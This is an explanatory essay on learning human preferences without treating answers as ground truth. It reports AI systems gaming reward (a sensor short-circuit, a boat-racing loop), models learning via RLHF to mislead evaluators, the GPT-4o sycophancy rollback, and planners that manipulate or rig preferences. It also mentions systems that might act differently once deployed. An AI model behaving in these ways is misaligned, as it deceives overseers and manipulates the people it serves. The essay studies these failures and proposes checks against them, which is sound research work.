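Suppose the designers score the assistant on whether the woman approves the coast plan, and the assistant assigns equal probability to her preferring the coast or the job. On the earlier figures, she would approve the plan 75% of the time after a bad day and 50% on an ordinary day. The assistant therefore scores better by asking after a bad day, even though her answer then gives only 0.09 bits of information about her preference, compared with 0.53 on an ordinary day. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards approval favours whatever timing and wording bring approval.

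A more accurate world model doesn't remove this incentive. Demski has pointed out that an AI can predict feedback very well with a model that defines people's values as whatever their feedback indicates. Such a model can't treat any feedback as manipulated, so if the assistant talks the woman into typing "the coast", the model implies that she wants the coast. Demski sees the same problem in a system that learns from a reward button. The most accurate explanation of its reward is that the button produces it, but the designers want the system to explain the reward by what people value, even if that predicts the reward slightly less well.

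More answers won't correct either mistake, because the wrong model predicts them all. Demski's proposal to let people criticise an AI's reasoning would help here. The woman could reject the explanation "she wants whatever she last said" even if it had never made a wrong prediction.

### A channel that can't reveal its own faults

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the reward that an AI observes from the true reward, which is what its designers care about. In each situation s, a corruption function C turns one into the other:

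observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s))

In one hypothetical example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In a real case, an AI playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. This kind of reward corruption differs from random noise because the errors don't necessarily average out.

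If corruption can take any form, the robot can't learn what is good. For any world it might be in, there is an opposite world in which every true reward r is 1 − r and the corruption function reverses the change. The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and doing better in one means doing worse in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every method's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst method. Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite pair creates the same difficulty, but the reversal is in the person's planning rather than in the channel.

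An AI that treats the observed reward as evidence instead of as its goal can still miss almost all of the true reward available. Everitt and colleagues show this in an easy setting, where few situations are corrupt, many are rewarding, and the AI can go anywhere and stay there. The AI explores, works out which observation best indicates a high true reward, and stays where it gets that observation. If that place is corrupt, the AI will never find out, because it learns about each place only by being there. This is a worst-case result, and an AI with a good prior may do well on average, but treating answers as evidence is not a safeguard in itself.

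The AI does better if it can learn about one situation while it is in another. If at most q places distort what the AI hears, and it can hear about the shower from more than 2q places, most of the reports must be right. One place that the designers know to be safe would also be enough. If at most one setting distorts the woman's answers, the assistant could ask her about the coast at home, at work and at her sister's house, and accept the answer she gives in at least two of them. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as careful evaluations, stories and observed behaviour.

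However, the assistant itself influences all three places. The majority rule assumes that the corruption in each place is fixed, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the AI's actions can change it.

Where an AI can't cross-check, Everitt and colleagues suggest that it stop always choosing the highest-scoring option. A quantiliser instead picks at random from the options that score above some threshold. They tested this in a small simulated grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and four good tiles worth 0.9 each. A standard learner spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, so its average observed reward was 0.92 but its average true reward was 0.01. The best quantiliser had about the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77, though its results varied widely between runs. With only one good tile, the best quantiliser's true reward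 fell to 0.38. The method therefore depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones, which may not be true of plans produced by an AI skilled at winning approval.

### Rigging and influence

The robot in the shower finds a corrupt channel by accident. An AI that acts on its goal while still learning what the goal is can also steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have.

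A process is unriggable if the reward function the AI expects to learn, on average, is the same whatever the AI does. It is uninfluenceable if the AI learns its reward function only by discovering facts about the world:

P(reward function | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

The AI's actions can affect how much it learns about which world it is in, but not which reward function belongs to that world. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

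Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child would earn a reward of 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor.

| What the child expects | What happens when the child picks a parent | The learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | The child discovers a fact that was already settled | Uninfluenceable |
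| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently | If the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career, but the child can't predict which way | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child decides its own career | Riggable |

In the last case, a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. The child would do so even if asking her lowered the reward by 1 point in either career, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. The child would then be accepting a guaranteed loss by the standards of both careers to get the convenient answer.

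Armstrong and colleagues trained simple learners on a grid version of the problem, in which each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When the mother always said "banker" and the father always said "doctor", a learner with a riggable process walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, then walked back. It earned 9.5 but could have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents always said "doctor", the learner asked neither of them. Without an answer, it gave each career a 50% chance of being right, so going for the money still seemed worth 4.9.

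An unriggable process can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and the AI is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it will want its opponent to win. The swap doesn't change the average goal, since the AI still has an even chance of wanting white to win. But the AI makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

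The planning assistant could rig its learning if its designers fixed how it interprets answers while the rest of its world model kept improving. Suppose they told it that the woman's answers are 90% reliable on any evening. It then learns, correctly, that she says "the coast" 75% of the time after a bad day. If it asks after a bad day, the probability it expects to end up giving the coast is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

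The figure is 0.50 on an ordinary day. If the coast plan is easier for the assistant to carry out, the assistant gains by waiting for a bad day.

With the correct answer model, it gains nothing by waiting. After a bad day, "the coast" raises its estimate to 60% and "the job" lowers it to 20%, so the average is

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50

This is a clear advantage of modelling answers over relying on a trusted human channel. It holds only if the answer model is right about the assistant's influence as well as the bad day, and if the assistant can't change her preference.

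Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If designers tell an AI to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour, the AI can write its own function and put it in the envelope. If they tell it to maximise whatever would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned the AI on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. The assistant's goal could likewise be whatever the woman would have said on Saturday if it had never contacted her.

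The drawback is that the designers have to get the rule right in advance. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, but Demski wants people to be able to correct every part of the process as they go. The designers would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the AI to apply them. And if the assistant had never contacted the woman, she would not have read the flood map it found for her, so her answer might be worse informed than the one she gives now.

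### What trained systems have done

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two language models, both small by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They trained two versions of the first model, one with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

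| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The outputs were hardly more accurate after RLHF. The question-answering model had learned to pick evidence selectively or make it up. The other model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong. The evaluators still wanted correct outputs, and Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct judgements, so RLHF had changed their answers but not their preferences. A probe that had almost perfectly detected a deliberately planted flaw in another model did no better than chance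 here.

The study shows that this can happen, but not how common it is in current systems. Three minutes is very little time to check a claim against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). For the programs, Wen and colleagues based the reward on passing the two simplest tests instead of on human approval, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts matched each other.

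A case involving far more people followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

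The trial was a weak check because flattery can raise users' approval in a trial just as it does in training. The expert testers provided partly independent evidence, of the kind Everitt and colleagues recommend, but OpenAI gave it too little weight.

More recent models are also very good at changing people's minds on purpose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. This held even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI was still more persuasive in a follow-up where the experts practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at key moments.

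The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying large amounts of information quickly. Coached experts matched an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length. A designer could therefore limit an assistant's influence by limiting how much it writes, though this would also make it less informative. The experiments measured how persuasive an AI can be when persuasion is its task, so they don't show that a planning assistant would try to persuade anyone. But they suggest that the woman couldn't count on out-arguing an assistant whose training rewarded approval.

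### When the preference itself changes

An accurate answer model helps when the assistant could distort what the woman says, but not when her preference itself changes, because her new answer is then true. The model could even make matters worse, since an assistant that understands how her preferences form is also better able to change them.

The assistance game leaves this out because it treats θ, what the person wants, as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets θ change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one, he rates that at −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at 100. His ratings then add up to 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so an AI that maximizes the sum of his ratings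 as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Making the AI plan less far ahead would protect Bob but not everyone. Clickbait gets a click immediately but damages the reader's trust later, so an AI that plans only one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find a problem with each of them.

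| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI may give her preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves of the result |
| The person at the start | The AI may hold her to her old preferences, or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
| The person as she would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her |
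| The person at each moment, as long as the AI doesn't alter how her preferences develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Some influence pays off immediately |
| One version of her that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Every version she could become, each comparing the result with having no AI | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

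They regard standard RLHF as close to the second row, because raters judge an output after it has had its effect on them.

Relying on a person's earlier preferences can also go badly, though it looks like the cautious choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI serving this ambition pushes him into a life of writing. When he finds that he dislikes it, the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted it to.

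Suppose the woman now rates a year at the coast at 4 and a year in her job at 6. After a year of the assistant's articles, she would rate them at 9 and 3. She now prefers the job by 2 points but would then prefer the coast by 6, and even with a perfect model of both preferences, the assistant wouldn't know which to serve. Carroll and colleagues conclude that this problem would remain even if an AI knew everyone's preferences and how they would change.

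If the assistant followed the last row of the table, it couldn't move her to the coast, because the earlier woman would be worse off than if she had stayed in her job. But it could suggest keeping the job and spending a fortnight by the sea each year if the earlier woman would rate that at 7 and the later woman at 5, because both would prefer it to the job alone. This rule works well when a person's possible selves largely agree, but it allows very little when they don't.

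The numbers also don't show whether a preference changed through manipulation or education. They would fit both a woman who disliked the sea until somebody taught her to swim and one who changed her mind after reading a year of one-sided articles. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make the influence seem welcome.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that some influence is unavoidable. They cite evidence that people form preferences partly by acting, using tools and answering questions, so even asking the woman about the coast may affect what she wants. This makes three of the rules in the table harder to apply, because they rely on knowing how she would have developed without the AI. Kanwal and Tran would instead judge an AI by how people's preferences develop while they use it. For example,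 people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on good information rather than manipulation.

These are sensible standards, but the first is weak on its own. The woman might later sincerely endorse the year of articles because she now loves the sea. Somebody also has to decide what counts as good information, and a company that sells the assistant has its own interests in that decision.

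Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may help to let people express preferences about being influenced. The woman could decide in advance how the assistant may influence her, and decide later where to live. She might accept the flood map, both budgets and two weeks in a rented cottage, but refuse a steady supply of one-sided articles. If the influences she had accepted led her to want to live on the coast, the assistant would follow her new preference.

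This division would handle many ordinary cases, but not all. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She presumably made the rule because she expected to want to break it, so the assistant can't follow either instruction without overriding the other.

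## Checking the result without an answer key

Developers usually test a trained system by holding back some labelled examples and counting how often its outputs match the labels. For the planning assistant, the labels would be the woman's answers, so a human simulator, which reproduces her mistakes, would score higher than an assistant that correctly modelled what she wanted.

If answers are not ground truth, a high score can't prove that the model of her preferences is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite pair would get a perfect score. A low score is still informative, because an assistant that agrees with only half of her answers has learned little about her. Developers can only look for particular faults, and to find them they need evidence other than the answers the system learned to predict.

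### Who can say what people value

Sophie Bridgers and Charlie Steiner disagreed about how to get that evidence. In a post for a Google DeepMind team that studies how people and AI can work together to check other AI systems, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues proposed two methods. Rater assistance gives a human rater an AI helper that can point out flaws, and hybridization combines separate human and AI judgements according to which is likely to be more reliable on each case. The team expected people to remain necessary even if AI became the better rater overall. One reason, which *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) repeats, is that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions of human preference.

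Steiner replied that this assumption is convenient on easy problems but breaks down on hard ones. People sometimes give an answer and then disagree with it when asked about it. The woman might say that her mother should move in, then say she doesn't trust answers she gives out of guilt and would rather rely on the assistant's estimate. Treating her as right by definition both times would lead to a contradiction.

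Bridgers answered that the team meant that a value is a human value only if people hold it, and that an action nobody would endorse in the best conditions can't be in line with human values. The team hadn't meant that people always describe their values well, since tiredness, time pressure or a badly designed task can make anyone inaccurate. She conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word and suggested saying instead that people are by definition the source of information about human values.

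She wanted people to give that information under better conditions, with deliberation, expert judgement from several cultures, incentives to reflect, and AI help against bias. Her example was writing a constitution for an AI. People would discuss a series of questions, and the AI would turn their answers into draft rules and show how the rules applied to particular situations. People would then criticise the draft, and the AI could object if a criticism contradicted what they had said before.

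Steiner agreed that people are the source, but he thought that making them more accurate would fail as the main strategy, because they are inconsistent even in conditions everyone would consider neutral. Their conclusions depend on partly arbitrary things, such as what they have read and how someone framed the argument. Some may also see their snap judgements as an important part of who they are. He wanted the AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement.

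Bridgers's definition does set a minimum, because a plan is bad for the woman if nobody, including her, would endorse it even in the best conditions. But the definition doesn't identify the best conditions, and it doesn't settle whether the coast is right for her if she endorses it after reading one set of articles and rejects it after reading another. Steiner's objection is strongest in that case and weaker when somebody can remove the cause of an error, such as a bad day or a clause on page 14. His own strategy also needs much of the work Bridgers recommends, because an AI can't learn which of the woman's views stay the same when conditions change until somebody has asked her under several different conditions.

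### The predicted committee

Steiner went further, arguing that a committee that reviews an AI's proposals doesn't have to meet if the AI can accurately predict what it would say. The committee is a physical system, so a capable AI could make this prediction before an important decision and treat it as the feedback.

Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate, or that the AI had learned values robust to disagreement. She thought people would have to evaluate this in some form. If the AI passed, they could evaluate it less afterwards, but they would still need to monitor it because values change and systems drift.

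Steiner's argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on whether the predictions are accurate. The direct test is to convene real committees for a sample of proposals and compare their verdicts with the predictions. Good results on ordinary proposals would not be enough, because an AI that searches for the best plan will often propose something unusual. So Bridgers is right that prediction can't replace people until people have tested it.

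An accurate prediction would also reproduce the committee's faults, so a predicted committee that read one-sided articles would be as one-sided as a real one. But predictions take little compute, so an AI could predict a hundred committees with different members and reading lists, and act only on proposals that nearly all of them accept. That would bring the predicted committee closer to the robust notion of values that Steiner wants.

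He added that human control in the physical world is more open to manipulation than control inside the AI's own decision procedure. This is partly right, since nobody can bribe a predicted committee or schedule its meeting late at night. But the AI could still search for a proposal that persuades the committee. If one in 1,000 misleading wordings would get a bad plan approved, a search through 10,000 of them would have a more than 99.99% chance of finding one that works.

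Bridgers also warned against paternalism, in which an AI assumes it knows best and ignores people who disagree. As the off-switch calculations showed, an assistant that is sure of its own estimate can have a reason to bypass the woman. Developers can check its records for signs of this. If it discounts 40% of her objections to its plans but only 5% of her approvals, they should suspect that the answer model is biased toward the assistant's plans.

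Finally, she warned that an advanced system might recognise a test and behave differently once deployed. This counts against relying on a predicted committee, but it also limits any test that involves real people. Continued checks during ordinary use help only if the system can't tell when they are happening.

Shao (2026) tested a simple version of the predicted committee in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. Shao used records of 100 small groups who had discussed a logic puzzle in which people choose the cards they must turn over to test a rule. For each group, Shao created a matching group of AI agents and gave each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion. The agents then talked, and Shao compared how the human and AI discussions ended.

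The agents agreed with each other far more often than the people did. In the 45 groups where every person had posted a message, all the members ended with the same answer 51.1% of the time. The matching AI groups did so 85.2% of the time when the model replied directly and 95.6% when it reasoned first. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, because about a fifth of the people had never posted, whereas nearly all the agents had. The gap was even larger in the planned comparison of all 100 groups.

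This result shows that a unanimous vote by simulated people can be weak evidence of what real people would decide. But it comes from one puzzle, with one main model and agents that knew very little about the people they represented, so a better-informed AI might not fail in the same way.

Good reasoning also doesn't make a group of models good at predicting people. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that models from three companies were more accurate after discussing a question, on tasks that ranged from estimation to forecasting. An assistant might sensibly consult such a group about flood risk, but if people would get the question wrong, the group's correct answer is a wrong prediction of what people would say.

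### Five partial checks

Several checks can expose faults in a model of preferences without a complete answer key. Each misses some faults, so developers need more than one.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions that developers hold back from training | A model that is wrong where people are reliable | Errors that appear only on hard questions |
| Questions that are hard for the person but that experts have settled | A model that copies people's mistakes | Mistakes about values that no expert can settle |
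| The same question in another wording or order | An estimate that follows the wording | A mistake that survives every wording |
| Estimated error rates, compared by difficulty | Too much confidence on hard questions | Errors that people make every time |
| Forecasts of what people will say after longer reflection | A model that treats today's answer as final | A bias that reflection doesn't remove |

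### Easy questions and settled questions

On easy questions, the woman's answers are close to ground truth. She knows whether she would rather receive her pension monthly or yearly, so an assistant that gets this wrong has a fault. If it answers all of 100 such questions correctly, its developers can be about 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 3% of questions of the same kind.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models trained at one level of difficulty perform at others. They took six sets of questions with known answers and ranked the questions in each set by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had performed on them. They then divided each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the others.

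The models gained most on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions, a model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was wide, training could leave a model worse than before. The researchers also found little relation between difficulty for models and difficulty for people, as shown by measures such as school grade or expert ratings.

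Other evidence is more favourable. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models that learned from easier maths problems and improved results on harder ones by 8–10% over majority voting. Success on easy questions may therefore carry over to harder ones, but a developer has to test this.

Experts can help with some of the harder questions. The woman may not know whether a pension that rises by 2% a year will keep up with prices, but a financial adviser can work it out for any given rate of inflation. The developers can give the assistant only ordinary clients' answers, then test whether its conclusions match the adviser's more closely than the clients' answers do. A good assistant should predict both the clients' mistakes and the correct answers.

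Jain and colleagues provide a realistic example of such questions with 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written for users. Each sentence had a carefully checked label for whether it was accurate. In their first experiment, 475 online workers rated the sentences without help. An AI fact-checker rated them too, making repeated attempts at each one, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the same verdict.

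| Who rated | All 1,918 sentences | 280 sentences where the AI was least confident |
|---|---|---|
| Individual workers | 75.1% | – |
| Majority of workers | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% | 60.5% |

Using the workers' majority verdict on the 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when workers could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations. This supports Bridgers's view that better conditions produce better judgements, at least on questions of fact.

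Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided workers on the sentences the AI had got wrong. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy. A developer who builds an answer key with AI help therefore risks copying the AI's mistakes into the key, and checking against that key will not reveal them.

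Even a perfect score here would leave open the main question of whether the assistant has modelled the woman's preferences correctly. An adviser can tell her how far her pension will go, but not how much income she would give up for a sea view. An assistant might therefore model her ignorance of inflation very well while badly misrepresenting her wish to be a good daughter.

### Changing the wording and repeating the question

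Developers can test the assistant's prediction of a person's answer separately from its estimate of what that person wants by swapping the order of two plans. If the person tends to choose whichever plan comes first, the predicted answer should change but the estimate should stay the same. If both change, the assistant is treating the person's answers as what they want. If neither changes, it has missed the effect of the order.

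The size of these changes should match how people behave. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions had eight features, including the years of life the patient would gain and the number of children who depended on them. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in random order.

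When people saw the same comparison again, they changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average. They changed it more often when some advantages favoured one patient and some favoured the other. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier and smaller study, asked people to make the same kind of choice on ten occasions over two weeks.

Developers can also check error estimates without an answer key by asking the same question repeatedly. Suppose 20% of the woman's replies to one question differ from her usual reply. If her preference stayed the same throughout, 20% of her replies are wrong if the usual reply is right, and 80% are wrong if it isn't. Her error rate on that question is therefore at least 20%, and an assistant that assumes 10% is overconfident. If she always gives the same reply, her error rate could be 0% or 100%. Like Xing's test on Chatbot Arena votes, repetition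 can't reveal a bias that has the same effect every time.

Developers should make this comparison separately for easy and hard questions, because an assistant that is too cautious on eighty easy questions and too confident on twenty hard ones may look right on average.

They should also compare results person by person. Keswani and colleagues trained a model for each participant and tested it on answers it hadn't seen. The models were wrong about 16 percentage points more often for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people who were steady in both. For the unsteady group, errors also increased with time since training in three of four tests. Some of this gap would remain even with a perfect model of preferences, because an unsteady person's answers are harder to predict. Developers also can't tell from the errors whether someone was tired or had reconsidered.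 The researchers conclude that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices.

Rewording a question can also expose an assistant that has learned a familiar answer. In Shao's experiment, the AI groups that reasoned first were unanimously right in 84.0% of cases with the classic card puzzle. Shao then replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic. The groups still agreed in 98.7% of cases, but they chose the correct cards in only 24.7% and the wrong ones in 74.0%. An assistant trained on thousands of accounts of happy retirements by the sea could have the same weakness, so its developers might test it by describing the plan without the words "coast" or "retire".

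### Forecasting what people will say later

The assistant should also be able to predict how the woman's answer will change. On the bad evening, it could record a 60% probability that she will still choose the coast after she has studied both budgets and spent two weeks in a rented cottage. The developers would seal the forecast and ask her again afterwards. Someone else should choose what she reads in the meantime, because an assistant that influences her can make its own forecast come true. One client's answer can't confirm a probability of 60%, but among 1,000 clients with the same forecast, about 600 should still choose the coast.

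Later answers are worth predicting because people's judgements change over time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews evidence that immediate judgements rely on salient cues such as fluency, while later ones can reflect what happened when people acted on the advice. Deliberative polls measure such changes in political opinions. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, then poll them again (*DeliberationBench*, 2026).

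*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used one of these polls to test five language models. In 2019, 526 American voters answered questions before and after a deliberation called America in One Room. Wali and Tayyab told each model to answer as a particular participant, described by 13 facts such as age, party and income, once without the briefing materials and once with them. The average changes on five questions about the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 10, were as follows (positive numbers mean more hostility):

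| Who answered | Average change |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction, three models moved five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek V3 hardly moved. The comparison is a little unfair because the models only read a briefing, while the people also met one another and heard from experts. All five models are older than today's leading systems, which may do better.

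A control experiment matters more for anyone who wants to copy the test. Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini each became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in people who had deliberated about politics. A developer who checked only the direction of the change would have passed both models, even though their response had nothing to do with the arguments. If the developers give the assistant a pasta recipe in place of the woman's two budgets, its forecast should barely change.

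An average can also be right when the predictions for individuals are useless. Shuffling the predicted answers among the people they were meant for would leave the average and the spread unchanged. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied models of 2,058 individuals, each based on more than 500 of that person's earlier answers. Earlier work had found that these models predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. In 12 behavioural studies, Wang and colleagues found that the models could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average, which is the information an assistant with one client needs.

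A system can forecast some answers and ask people for the rest. The system in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) answered survey questions for online workers when it was more than 75% confident and otherwise asked them. It answered about half the questions itself, and its answers differed from what the workers later said by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. Bridgers could accept asking people fewer questions in this way after a successful evaluation, though an error of almost a full point might be too large for a decision about retirement.

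A later answer can be as poorly informed as an earlier one. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites a finding that discussion among like-minded people makes their opinions more extreme, so after a week with friends who love the sea, the woman might be more certain but no better informed. Kanwal and Tran also note that whether someone endorses a change on reflection depends on when they are asked. If her answers after a month and after a year differ, the forecasts can show whether the assistant expected the difference, but not which answer it should follow.

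### Signs that a system trusts answers again

A system can start out with a careful answer model and lose it through later training or a convenient shortcut. Developers can look for several signs:

- The assistant's estimate of what the woman wants always matches its forecast of what she will say. It should sometimes expect an answer that it considers mistaken.
- It becomes almost certain after hearing the same reply ten times in one evening.
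- It assumes the same error rate for pension payment dates as for a life she has never tried.
- Most of its remaining questions are hard, yet a couple of matching replies are enough for it to drop one.
- Users' approval rises while accuracy on expert-settled questions stays flat, as it nearly did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.
- The developers score it against simulated people and have stopped comparing those with real ones. In one comparison in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulated respondents had similar averages to the people they stood for but varied less.
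- It discovers a new pattern in her errors but leaves the conclusions it drew from her earlier answers unchanged.
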